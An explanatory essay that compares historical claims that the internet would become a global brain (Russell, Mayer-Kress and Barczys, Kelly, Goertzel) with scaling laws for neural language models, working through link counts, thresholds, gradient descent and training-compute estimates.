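# When size predicts intelligence: brain comparisons for the internet and scaling laws for neural networks

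## What is being counted: nodes, links, parameters and computation

Since the 1990s, writers on technology have tried to judge from a system's size how intelligent it is or soon will be. They count its parts or the work it does, then compare the total with that of a human brain or a smaller system of the same kind. A *size count* is any such raw total, for example of the pages on the web, the neurons in a brain, the adjustable numbers in a language model, or the arithmetic operations in a training run. A *brain-equivalence claim* is the claim that a system matches a brain in ability because it matches the brain on a size count.

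Two similar arguments from size have turned out very differently. In *We Are the Web*, a *Wired* article, Kelly (2005) treated web pages as neurons and hyperlinks as synapses, and found the web comparable in complexity to a human brain. He added that the web, unlike the brain, was doubling in size every few years. The web kept growing, but no mind appeared in it. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes. The models' errors shrank along a smooth curve as the models, their training text and the computation grew, and the researchers expected larger models to do better still. Larger models did, provided that the text and computation grew with them. By November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had described most methods of modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as ways of harnessing an intelligence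 that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Both arguments use growth in a number to predict growth in ability. The difference in what was counted explains much of why one failed and the other partly worked.

### Nodes, links, neurons and synapses

A network consists of nodes, such as people, computers or web pages, and links, which each connect two nodes. In an online encyclopedia, for example, the page on Paris is a node, and the hyperlink from it to the page on the Seine is a link.

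The nodes in a brain are neurons, or nerve cells. According to *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995), a typical neuron receives signals from 10,000 to 100,000 others through branching fibres called dendrites. The cell body combines these signals and may start a pulse, which a longer fibre, the axon, carries to as many as 1,000 other neurons. Some neurons in a cat's visual system respond to a bar at a particular angle. Signals pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses, which change with learning. After an animal has felt a shock each time a red light came on, altered synapses link the two events.

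### How a network learns from its errors

An artificial neural network is a program whose nodes do simple arithmetic. Each link multiplies the number that passes along it by a weight, and each node adds up the numbers it receives, plus its own constant. These weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, which are adjusted during training. At each training step, the network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and the training procedure changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

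Two parameters are enough to show it. Suppose a network has to predict a taxi fare from the length of the ride. It multiplies the distance *x* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

prediction = *w* × *x* + *b*

Training starts from arbitrary values, say *w* = 1 and *b* = 0. The first example is a ride of 2 kilometres that cost 5 euros. The network predicts 2 euros, which is 3 too low, so the squared error is 9. Calculus then gives the slope for each parameter, which is how fast the squared error changes as that parameter rises. For *w* the slope is 2 × (prediction − fare) × *x* = 2 × (−3) × 2 = −12, and for *b* it is 2 × (−3) = −6. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter slightly reduces the error, and a small change in *w* has twice the effect of the same change in *b*. Each parameter is then moved in the direction opposite to its slope, by a small fraction of the slope's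 size. Here the fraction is 0.05, so *w* rises by 0.6 and *b* by 0.3.

| Step | Ride and fare | *w*, *b* before | Prediction | Squared error | *w*, *b* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 km, 5 euros | 1, 0 | 2 | 9 | 1.6, 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 km, 5 euros | 1.6, 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.9, 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 km, 3 euros | 1.9, 0.45 | 2.35 | 0.42 | 1.965, 0.515 |

The third step, on a different ride, also improves the estimate for the first ride, from 4.25 to about 4.45 euros. After many passes over the two rides, the parameters settle at *w* = 2 and *b* = 1, which means a fixed charge of 1 euro plus 2 euros per kilometre, a tariff that nobody wrote into the program. If this is the real tariff, the network will also correctly predict 9 euros for a 4-kilometre ride, even though its examples included no ride of that length.

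Language models learn by the same cycle, with many layers of nodes between input and output and far more parameters. Kimi K3, the largest model with downloadable weights when it came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It uses only 104 billion of them, called its *active parameters*, on any one piece of input, because its designers divided much of the network into 896 blocks, of which 16 work at a time.

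### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

The pieces of input are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A model might read "unbelievable" as "un", "believ" and "able". The text that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word, but this ratio depends on the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open language models. The smallest has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, and the rest have 250,624. With the smaller vocabulary, the same text becomes more tokens, so a trillion tokens can be less text for one model than for another.

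*Loss*, also called log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a model gives "France" a probability of 0.9 after "Paris is the capital of", and gives the correct token in another sentence a probability of only 0.05, the two errors are 0.11 and 3.00, and the loss over the pair is about 1.55. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 4.7, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 4.7 equally likely tokens.

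*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. *Reinforcement learning* is a later stage that rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied both stages to chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small language models to predict the next token in human games written as text, with four tokens per move. After an intermediate stage of training on written-out lines of play, the models attempted chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise, and training then made the rewarded play more likely. Companies follow the same order at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and then applied reinforcement learning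 separately in mathematics, coding and other fields.

### Six operations per parameter per token

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of ordinary decimal numbers. For pretraining a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In the taxi network, the computer multiplies once and adds once to use the weight *w*, which accounts for the first two of the six operations. The other four are for the correction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, explains that the computer has to work out how the error depends on each parameter and how it depends on the output of each node, which the layers further back need for their own corrections. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the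 prediction. The rule leaves out *attention*, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at typically under 10% of the total computation for the models it analysed. This share grows with the length of the text that a model reads at once, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for studies of scaling, keeps the factor of 6 but adds a term for attention.

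The 32B model in the K2-Horizon family makes a convenient example. It has 32.2 billion parameters, leaving aside the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, and its makers pretrained it on 21.9 trillion tokens:

6 × (32.2 × 10⁹) × (21.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need more than 130 years for that.

For a network that is only partly active, the formula uses the number of active parameters. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts every parameter the network uses in making one prediction, and counts a layer three times if it runs three times. The flagship of the K2-Horizon family has 376 billion parameters, 23.6 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It has almost twelve times the parameters of the 32B model but took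 half the pretraining compute, so which of the two is bigger depends on what is counted.

Computation for reinforcement learning must be counted separately, because the model first generates its own attempts, and every token it generates uses computation before any parameter is updated. Pretraining still took most of the compute for K2-Horizon's flagship model, but the balance can shift. Shen and colleagues compared ways of dividing a given compute budget for four models. For the smallest, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

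### The argument from size

With the terms in place, the argument behind a brain-equivalence claim fits in four lines.

1. Human brains are intelligent.
2. A human brain has about *N* units, or *N* links.
3. This system has about *N* as well, or soon will.
4. So this system is, or soon will be, as intelligent as a human brain.

The synapse count to be matched is uncertain. Mayer-Kress and Barczys put the human cortex at 10 billion neurons and up to 10¹⁸ synapses, but their own figure for inputs per neuron implies at most 10¹⁵. Kelly's comparison implies about 10¹⁴. A system that matched Kelly's figure would still fall short of 10¹⁸ by a factor of ten thousand.

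The argument's conclusion would not follow even from exact counts. Before training, the 32B model had the same 32.2 billion parameters as it did at the end, connected in the same way, but their values were arbitrary. A model in that state can do little better than spread its guesses evenly over the vocabulary, which for 250,624 tokens means a loss of about 12.4. Everything the model could do later came from training, which changed only the parameters' values.

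A fifth premise would therefore have to explain why ability rises with the count. It would have to identify a process that sets the links so that the units do something useful together, and show either that the brain and the system share this process or that their different processes yield about as much ability per unit. Kaplan and colleagues supplied such a process by training every model to predict the same kind of text and correcting its errors, so a difference in size could show up as a difference in loss.

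The writers on the internet recognized that size alone was not enough. Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected higher abilities to emerge once a network had enough nodes, enough connections per node, enough activity, and connections of "the right kind". The last condition outlines a fifth premise, but nobody could check it without knowing which kind is right. Kelly came closer to what such a premise needs by proposing a process in which people teach the web by using it, since each click on a link strengthens a node somewhere. But a click records only what one person wanted at one moment. No procedure measured the web's overall error on any task and then adjusted its hyperlinks to reduce that error.

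### Threshold, trend and comparison

People who argue from a size count may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

A *threshold* claim is a claim that an ability appears once the count passes a certain value. The writer Peter Russell, whose idea Mayer-Kress and Barczys took up, proposed that a new level of organisation tends to emerge at around 10 billion tightly but flexibly coupled units. Testing such a claim requires comparing several otherwise similar systems on either side of the threshold to see whether ability jumps between them. Laws that impose duties for models above a set amount of training compute also use a threshold, but a legislator can defend it without believing that anything changes suddenly at that point.

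A *trend* claim is that within one family of systems, built and trained alike, a higher count goes with more ability. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence for this in models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They fitted a formula, or *scaling law*, in which each doubling of the parameter count lowers the loss by about 5%. Changing a model's proportions while keeping its parameter count fixed altered the loss by only a few percent over a wide range, which is good evidence that the count itself was informative within this family. They also noted that some constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Such a curve provides no way to work out where a brain would fall on it.

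The third kind, a *comparison* between different kinds of system, requires an exchange rate, such as how many hyperlinks equal one synapse or how many computers equal one neuron. Kelly (2008), in *Infoporn*, argued that a hyperlink is much like a synapse because both make associations between nodes. That similarity does not establish a rate, and without a rate the result depends on the choice of unit. Mayer-Kress and Barczys matched a neuron's cell body to a person at a workstation, while Kelly matched a neuron to a page. In Kelly's 2005 figures alone, the web had about as many pages as a brain has neurons, a hundredth as many links as a brain has synapses, and, counting the transistors in every connected computer, millions of times as many transistors as a brain has neurons.

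## The ten-billion-unit threshold and the internet brain of 1995

The idea that a mind might form once enough people were connected is older than the web. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, set it out in his 1982 book *The Global Brain*. He put the threshold for a new level of organisation at about ten billion (10¹⁰) tightly but flexibly coupled units, based on earlier steps in evolution. By his count, a simple cell has about ten billion atoms, and the cortex, the part of the human brain responsible for thinking and perception, has about ten billion nerve cells. Humanity would be next, because population growth was slowing and the population might level off near ten billion.

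Russell treated the figure as approximate. According to PCI's *The Global Brain*, a reader's summary of the book with page references, he thought the new level might emerge at 8 billion people or not until 11 billion. He also required the units to be diverse, organised and connected, which for people meant joining into larger groups, specialising and sharing information. There were only 440 million telephones in 1980, but data-processing capacity was doubling every two and a half years, and he projected that telecommunications could match the complexity of a brain by 2000. He thought even that might not be enough, and devoted the second part of the book to meditation and other ways of changing human consciousness.

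In *Towards a Global Brain*, an updated chapter of the book, Russell adds a parallel from embryology. From about eight weeks after conception, nerve cells multiply rapidly for some five weeks. Then this slows and the cells start to link up. By adulthood, many of them connect directly with as many as 250,000 others. Russell saw the same two stages in the human population, which was growing more slowly while its communications spread. But a mouse's brain also adds cells first and then links them, so the parallel doesn't support a threshold at ten billion.

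### Atoms, cells and people

Russell's figure for the cell excludes the atoms in water molecules, as Mayer-Kress and Barczys explain in a footnote. The bacterium *E. coli*, their example of a simple cell, also contains about 40 billion water molecules. At three atoms each, these add 120 billion atoms and bring the total to about 1.3 × 10¹¹.

For the brain, Russell counted only the neurons in the cortex. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels objected that the whole human brain seems to have 100 billion neurons, and concluded in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that this invalidates any argument that the world's population will soon reach a brain-like level. A figure for the whole brain does not show that Russell's figure for the cortex is wrong. But if the bacterium's water and the rest of the brain are included, the two counts still match, at about 10¹¹, and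 humanity falls short by a factor of more than ten. Humanity is close to the threshold only under Russell's narrower counts, and he had no theory of why ten billion matters that could settle which counts to use.

The number of atoms also depends on the type of cell. A typical human cell has roughly a thousand times the volume of *E. coli*, and so roughly a thousand times as many atoms.

Counterexamples to the ten-billion threshold are easy to find. Many-celled animals were a new level of organisation by anyone's account, including Russell's, yet the adult roundworm *C. elegans* has only about a thousand body cells. Russell also described beehives and flocks of birds as superorganisms. A hive has tens of thousands of bees, and the largest flock he mentioned had 150 million birds, less than 2% of ten billion. Van Till's later restatement, *Ten Billion Treshold for Evolutionary Leaps in Cooperation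 Capacity*, has the same problem. It requires at least ten billion components for such a leap, but counts the rise of agricultural and industrial society among the leaps. The world had about one billion people when industrial society arose.

Some systems far above the threshold also show no such change. A drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules, which constantly form and break bonds with their neighbours. Russell could fairly answer that the molecules are all alike and lack the organisation of a cell, but then diversity and organisation, rather than the number of units, explain the difference between the drop and the cell. World population passed 8 billion, the low end of Russell's range, in November 2022, with no abrupt change in how humanity was organised.

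### Workstations, lines and packets

Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a complexity theorist, and Cathleen Barczys, who had written her doctoral thesis on electrical activity in the human brain, moved the argument to the internet. Russell had seen computers mainly as a means of connecting people. In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, computers process information alongside people, and the two together make up the brain. The comparison rests on function rather than physical likeness:

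| In the brain | On the internet |
|---|---|
| Cell body, which combines incoming signals and starts a pulse | A user at a workstation |
| Dendrites and axons, which carry signals in and out | Cables, satellite and microwave links |
| Signal across a synapse | A packet of data sent from one user to another |

The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, and the number of internet users was growing by 90% a year. Mayer-Kress and Barczys calculated that at that rate everyone would be online by 2001. In his updated chapter, written some fifteen years after the web began, Russell put the number of users at only "more than a billion".

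They also measured how tightly the network was coupled by timing a packet's round trip to a distant computer. It took a few milliseconds within a building or campus, 70 milliseconds between Urbana in Illinois and Berkeley in California, 300 to a university in Germany and 500 to one in Japan. They expected the longest delays to fall towards about 150 milliseconds, the limit set by the speed of light, and wrote of approaching the delays inside a brain. But another of their footnotes gives the round trip between two neurons as about 25 milliseconds for a typical brain rhythm, so even at that limit, a round trip between opposite sides of the Earth would take about six times as long. Packets also took longer paths, passing through 25 relays from Japan to Germany, whereas they estimated that two to four synapses separate any two neurons. These differences don't rule out a slow brain, and for exchanges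 between people they were content with replies within minutes or hours.

Mayer-Kress and Barczys also listed possible signs of a global brain. Groups of users would become active together when an event concerned them, as assemblies of neurons do in response to a stimulus. Regions of the network would specialise. Computer simulations would weed out bad models of the world, as dreaming may weed out memories. Network traffic would vary over a wider range of frequencies, as a child's brain waves do with age. The most important sign would be brief bursts of synchronous activity, because neuroscientists suspected that synchronised oscillations bind the separate features of an object into one perception.

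They admitted that it was unclear what synchronous activity would mean on the internet. It might show up in traffic curves, or in ideas that arise in many places at once. One of their examples was RSA-129, a code-breaking problem that students at MIT and some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries had solved over eight months. But people had organised that effort, and a few hundred of them were enough. Traffic curves are even weaker evidence, because people in the same time zone work and sleep at the same hours. Most of the signs could have appeared even if the network had no ability that its users lacked.

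The paper also considers whether people could perceive a global brain at all, since a neuron presumably knows nothing of the thoughts it helps produce. Users might notice only that things worked more smoothly, in which case hardly any observation could count against the hypothesis.

### Four conditions and one number

Mayer-Kress and Barczys set four conditions for a global brain but gave a value for only one, the number of nodes, which they took from Russell as ten billion. The other three were the number of links per node, the type of link and the level of activity. They still predicted a sudden transition once the network crossed a threshold that depended on all four conditions.

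Even the ten-billion figure was not firm. They wrote that the criteria depend on whether one has in mind a sea slug's brain or a human's, and expected the network to develop as nervous systems had, from a diffuse net through small clusters of nerve cells to a centralised brain. A sea slug has far fewer than ten billion neurons. If the internet could first develop something like a sea slug's brain, it would not need ten billion nodes to have a brain, and a single sudden transition is only one of several ways it might develop.

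The paper's figures for the brain don give a consistent number of links per node. The stated total of up to 10¹⁸ synapses would require 100 million inputs per neuron, which is more than the paper itself gives. Its figure for outputs, at most 1,000 per neuron, implies even fewer connections than its figure for inputs, at most 10¹³ in all. Every connection has one sender and one receiver, so counting from either end should give the same total, but the paper's figures differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

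Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a better way to work out how many links a global brain would need. Hibbard, in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, starts from a network's *diameter*, which he defines as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. If every node has *k* links, one step leads to *k* nodes, two steps to about *k*² and *d* steps to about *k* multiplied by itself *d* times. The whole network of *N* nodes is within reach when that product equals *N*, which gives

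diameter ≈ log *N* / log *k*

Mayer-Kress and Barczys estimated that if everyone knew ten to a hundred others, five to ten phone calls would find the one person in the world who could answer a question. The formula fits this estimate. For 5.7 billion people, it gives 4.9 steps if each person has a hundred acquaintances and 9.8 if each has ten.

According to research that Hibbard cites, larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, which keeps the network diameter at about 2.6 from mice to whales. He explained that learning requires short paths because feedback must reach a neuron while the stimulus is still present. A neuron has no memory that could match a late reward to an earlier signal.

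People cannot add links in this way. Hibbard noted that a person can follow only one or two conversations at a time and know only about 200 others well. Ten billion people with 200 links each would be about 4.3 steps apart on average. Each would need about 7,000 links to bring that down to 2.6. On this measure, population growth therefore makes the network less like a brain unless each person also gains links, whereas Russell thought it brought the global brain nearer.

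The calculation assumes that links are random, but a person's friends tend to know each other, which lengthens the paths. Hibbard conceded that people also remember and can connect a reward with something they did a month ago. He replied that human memory is finite, so a global brain that kept growing would eventually need machines as its largest nodes. He proposed an intelligent server that could converse with nearly all of humanity, which would reduce the diameter to about 2. However, a telephone exchange with a line to every home has the same diameter but no intelligence. The intelligence in Hibbard's design comes from the server, which would have to be built first.

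### Links that strengthen with use

Mayer-Kress and Barczys's description of the brain suggests some properties that the right kind of link might have. Some synapses excite the next neuron and others inhibit it, different regions have different wiring, and learning modifies the synapses themselves. An internet cable has none of these properties. It carries the next packet the same way whether the last one was valuable or useless, and the people at either end do all the learning.

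Heylighen saw this gap early. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, he wrote that none of the proposals he had read explained precisely how the network would learn, think or solve problems, so he and his colleague Johan Bollen tried to build a web that learned. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) wrote that neural networks correct their errors, whereas the web "evolves, but does not adapt". People kept adding pages and links, but nothing improved the structure as a whole.

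Their experiment used a miniature web of 150 pages, one for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a collection of English texts. Every page could link to every other, and each link had a strength, which at first was small and random. A visitor saw a noun and the ten words to which it was most strongly linked, chose the best association, and went on to that word's page, where the same thing happened again. After each choice the program adjusted the strengths by simple rules. Suppose a visitor went from "mind" to "idea" and then to "theory":

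| Rule | Link | Added strength |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: reward the link that the visitor followed | mind → idea, idea → theory | 1 each |
| Transitivity: link the start of two steps to their end | mind → theory | 0.5 |
| Symmetry: reward the reverse link | idea → mind, theory → idea | 0.3 each |

The transitivity and symmetry rules could put a word among the ten visible on a page even if nobody had chosen it from that page. If visitors then ignored it, other words overtook it. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with more than 600 volunteers each time, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run.

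The random lists soon became sensible. At the start, the ten words under "mind" included "table", "party" and "wife". After 4,200 choices, the list began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The links in the second run formed nine clusters of related words, such as "authority", "control", "power" and "influence". The two runs started from different random strengths and drew different volunteers, yet their clusters overlapped by 76%. This suggests that early chance differences did not determine the outcome, although Bollen and Heylighen considered two runs too few to be conclusive.

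Throughout the experiment the network had the same 150 nodes and 22,500 possible links, counting each word's link to itself. Only the link strengths changed, and those changes turned a random list of words into a usable map of associations. Counting nodes or possible links would not have revealed the difference. The network had a process for setting its links, which the internet described by Mayer-Kress and Barczys lacked.

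One weakness of the process was that it reinforced whatever visitors chose, and they mostly chose from the ten words already shown to them. Popular words drew more traffic and gained still more links, while the lists for rarely visited words stayed poor. The symmetry rule reduced this effect by creating links that led back out of the popular clusters. There was also no measure of error. The researchers judged the clusters largely by whether they looked right, and they mostly did, although "side" ended up among the words for thinking.

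They also tested the finished network on a television game in which players guess a word from clues. Heylighen programmed it to play by *spreading activation*. Each clue word receives a starting value and passes it along its links, with more going along stronger links, and the word with the highest total is the answer. Given "control" and "society", the network produced "government". Heylighen thought it played about as well as a person, within the limits of its 150 words, but gave no scores.

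Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, wanted to extend both mechanisms to the whole web. For example, someone whose dog kept licking the mirror would enter the words "dog", "licking" and "mirror". Activation would spread to "animal", "touching" and "glass", and from there to a document on why some animals like to touch glass, even if it mentioned neither dogs nor mirrors. They knew that their proposal resembled science fiction and that artificial intelligence had left many promises unfulfilled in its forty years, but they believed that millions of users could supply the common-sense knowledge earlier programs had lacked.

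There were practical obstacles. Web authors fix links in the text of their pages, and a server learned only which page a visitor had just left, whereas the transitivity rule also needs the page before that. A real page also contains more than links, so a visitor may follow a promising link and find nothing useful. Bollen and Heylighen suggested rewarding a link only if the visitor stayed for a while on the page it led to. Their *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web* describes a system they went on to build, which reordered a page's links according to the paths users took. All these changes concern how links form and change, and adding more pages would not have made any of them unnecessary.

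### Goertzel's supercomputer

The mathematician Ben Goertzel wanted size for the computing power it would give an artificial intelligence that people would design. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that the best computers of the mid-1990s were nowhere near a chicken's brain, but that all the computers on the web together might make up the difference. A purpose-built supercomputer would become outdated too fast. If 100,000 of the best chips took three years to assemble, and chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, the finished machine would have only the computing power of 25,000 new chips. The web's hardware would stay current because people kept buying new computers. Each page could carry a small program and act as a neuron or, better, as a group of neurons. Kelly later counted pages as neurons too, but Goertzel's pages would have done computation.

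His numbers show that a brain-equivalence claim depends heavily on how many neurons each computer is assumed to simulate. He put the brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹³ neurons. An accurate model of a single neuron needed about the power of a low-end workstation, while a typical workstation could run hundreds of highly simplified ones. At his lower figure, the internet would need 100 billion workstations to match the brain with accurate models, or several hundred million with simplified ones. Nobody could say which total was right because nobody knew how much of a neuron's inner working mattered for thought.

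Goertzel also expected size thresholds, but of a different sort from Russell's. He argued that some methods are inefficient in a small system and become much more efficient in a large one. That is plausible, but a network gains nothing by crossing such a threshold unless it is running the method. Goertzel drew much the same conclusion about his own project. He wrote that wiring pieces of cortex together at random would not make a working brain, and that a web full of clever programs would not make a mind without "clever organization". For the organisation he relied on his own theory, the psynet model, which describes a mind as a community of processes that continually transform one another. The computing power was on its way, but he acknowledged that the theory had not yet had a specific and definitive empirical test. He still expected a global web mind within years.

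### A brain made of people

A defender of the global brain can object that the phrase never had to mean a machine with its own mind. Heylighen defines it as the collectively intelligent network of people and their computers, stores of knowledge and means of communication. Mayer-Kress and Barczys similarly define it as a system in which many people and computers achieve more than any individual could, and they leave open whether it would be conscious. Much of their paper concerns practical work of this kind, such as linking news, polls and simulations across the internet to help manage the war in Bosnia.

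The prediction looks much better on this reading. Heylighen's best example is Wikipedia, which had more than 3 million articles in English by 2010 and contains far more than any one contributor knows. He explains its success by *stigmergy*, in which people coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared medium. Someone writes a short article, a stranger corrects a wrong date, and a third person adds a section. Nobody has to direct them, because they can see from the page what still needs doing.

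This success is not evidence for the threshold. Millions of people wrote Wikipedia, and 600 volunteers factored RSA-129. Diderot and d'Alembert led the group of writers who produced the French *Encyclopédie* long before the internet. Collective intelligence of this kind exists in groups of many sizes, and nobody has found a jump in it near ten billion. Heylighen, who has done more than most to defend the idea of a global brain, calls the numerical argument no more than "a coarse analogy".

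A network of people also differs from a brain in ways that a count of nodes leaves out. Each person can already read, reason and remember, so much of the intelligence in a jointly written encyclopedia comes from the individuals who wrote it. People also have interests of their own. Heylighen points out that individuals have rarely merged into a larger whole in evolution, because some profit from others' efforts without contributing, and a group needs ways to restrain these free riders. He suggests that shared rules and pressure to conform can do this, and that better communication helps them spread. Adding people can make free riding harder or easier to control, since any new member may contribute or free ride.

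## Web pages counted as neurons, 2005 to 2008

The 1995 paper treated people at workstations as the neurons of a global brain, but too few people were online to fill it. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, instead counted web pages as neurons, and there were already enough of them. His *We Are the Web*, published in August 2005 and again that November as *Unto us the Machine is born* (Kelly, 2005), described everything on the internet as one planet-sized computer, the Machine. The web's static pages, which are stored ready-made, had a trillion links between them, about a hundredth of his figure for the brain's synapses.

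Two years later, in a blog post called *Dimensions of the One Machine*, Kelly raised his figure for the number of links to 55 trillion. He also introduced a unit, the HB ("human brain"), and put the Machine's size at 1 HB. He repeated both figures in his talk *The next 5,000 days of the web* that December, and forecast six billion HB by 2040. In June 2008, Kelly wrote in *Wired* that the number of hyperlinks was "approaching" the number of synapses in a brain.

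Kelly did not think that the Machine was conscious. According to Wild Culture's transcript of his talk, he suggested thinking of it as a bacterium or a volvox, a pond alga that forms tiny round colonies, although he had compared its size to one human brain. But he expected it to grow smarter, and predicted in the 2005 article that within ten years the world would have "enough complexity to begin to learn".

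### Closing a hundredfold gap

Growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings. In the talk, Kelly used a doubling time of two years, so the web's trillion links would have reached 100 trillion (10¹⁴) in 2018. From his later figure of 55 trillion, less than one doubling remained. The target of 100 trillion is also uncertain, since a Gresham College lecture gives the brain 100 billion neurons with up to 10,000 connections each, or up to 10¹⁵ synapses.

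| Starting count | Synapses to match | Doublings needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion links in 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 6.6 | 2018 |
| 1 trillion links in 2005 | 10¹⁵ | 10.0 | 2025 |
| 55 trillion links in 2007 | 10¹⁴ | 0.9 | 2009 |
| 55 trillion links in 2007 | 10¹⁵ | 4.2 | 2016 |

The link count rose 55-fold between the two counts mainly because Kelly's 2007 post added 900 billion "deep" pages, which sit behind passwords or which a site such as Amazon assembles on request. He started from 20 billion searchable pages with an average of 62 links each, or 1.2 trillion links, hardly more than in 2005. He then assumed that the deep pages had 62 links each as well, so they account for nearly all of the 55 trillion. The number of deep pages is also partly a matter of definition, because a program can assemble a new page for every visitor.

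The 2005 figures already mixed two definitions of the web. Kelly gave it 600 billion pages with "dozens" of links each, which would make at least 14 trillion links, but his total of a trillion works out to fewer than two per page. He probably counted pages on the whole web but links only on the static part. At 62 links per page, a trillion links need only 16 billion pages, about a sixth as many as a brain has neurons. The static web therefore had fewer pages than a brain has neurons and fewer links than it has synapses. The whole web had several times as many pages as a brain has neurons, and its link count was much closer to the brain's synapse count than Kelly thought.

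Still, the broad count was plausible. In July 2008, Google engineers Jesse Alpert and Nissan Hajaj announced in *We knew the web was big* that the company's systems had found a trillion unique web addresses. At 62 links each, that would be 62 trillion links, though Alpert and Hajaj wrote only of "many trillions of connections". On this count, the web was within a factor of two of Kelly's target three years after his article, which makes his comparison a fair test of whether size was enough.

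All four years in the table have passed, and the web did not begin to think in any of them. Powerful AI arrived in the meantime, but it came from separate networks that developers trained on the web's text. The Long Now Foundation (2014) reports that Kelly was still quoting 55 trillion links in 2014, when his own doubling time implied a count of more than 500 trillion.

Kelly's forecast for 2040 fails on arithmetic alone. Doubling every two years gives 15 doublings in thirty years, so the equivalent of one human brain would grow to about 33,000. Reaching six billion takes more than 32 doublings, or more than one a year. He had reason to expect faster growth, because both the number of computers and the power of each were rising. If both doubled every two years, total power would grow about a billionfold in thirty years. But the world would then have some 40 trillion personal computers, several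 thousand for every person alive.

### What a hyperlink does

Apart from making associations between nodes, a hyperlink and a synapse have little in common:

| Property | Synapse | Hyperlink |
|---|---|---|
| What passes along it | A signal that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire | Nothing from page to page; a browser fetches the second page |
| Strength | Varies from synapse to synapse | None; the link is there or it isn't |
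| Effect of an error | Learning can strengthen or weaken it | None until somebody edits the page |
| Activity without a reader | Responds whenever a pulse arrives | None, unless a program follows the link |

The first row matters most. A web page, unlike a neuron, doesn't add up its inputs. The page on the Seine has the same text whether one page links to it or a million do, and no link can make it less likely to open, whereas an inhibitory synapse can make a neuron less likely to fire.

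Links are also used far less often than synapses. Kelly put the number of clicks at 100 billion a day, which over 55 trillion links averages one click per link every 550 days. The Gresham College lecture estimates that a synapse can transmit about 10 bits of information every second. Some links were far busier than the average, so most must have gone unused for years at a time.

An older version of the analogy, in Principia Cybernetica Project's *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain*, avoids some of these problems by comparing links with associations between concepts, such as "dog" and "bone", rather than with synapses. Kelly moved between the two versions, writing that an idea grows stronger as more synapses connect to it. But if a page corresponds to a concept, the number of pages should be compared with the number of concepts a person knows, which is less than 100 billion. Google's first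 index, in 1998, already had 26 million pages, far more than the number of words anyone knows, so on this version of the analogy the web passed the human mind in the 1990s.

### A billion separate computers

Kelly also counted transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip. In 2005 he multiplied a billion personal computers by a billion transistors each and got 10¹⁸. In 2007 he noted that most chips had fewer transistors and lowered the total to 170 quadrillion, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷. In the talk a month later, he showed that figure but then said a quadrillion transistors was almost the same as the number of neurons in a brain, which is wrong by a factor of 10,000 if a brain has 100 billion. The 2008 article returned to a billion chips with a billion transistors each, but gave the total as a million times the number of neurons instead of ten million times. In a later book, Kelly changed the 170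 quadrillion transistors to 170 quadrillion chips, which would be more than 20 million per person.

A correct total would not have helped much. If a thousand people each write a letter on a laptop, the laptops together have a thousand times as many transistors as one, but no letter is finished sooner or turns out better, because the laptops don't share results. The total does matter if a film studio uses the same laptops to draw the frames of a cartoon. Each machine draws different frames, a program collects them, and the film is ready up to a thousand times sooner. A weather forecast is harder to divide. Each laptop can calculate the weather for one region, but at every step it needs the latest results from the neighbouring regions, so slow connections leave the machines waiting.

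The transistor total is therefore at best a limit on what the machines could do if they worked on one task and exchanged results fast enough. Most of the billion computers in Kelly's count were doing unrelated things, and many were idle. His clock speeds also treat unrelated activity as one computation. People sent about two million emails a second, so he wrote that the Machine ran at two megahertz. But a processor's clock keeps the parts of one calculation in step, and most of those emails belonged to separate conversations.

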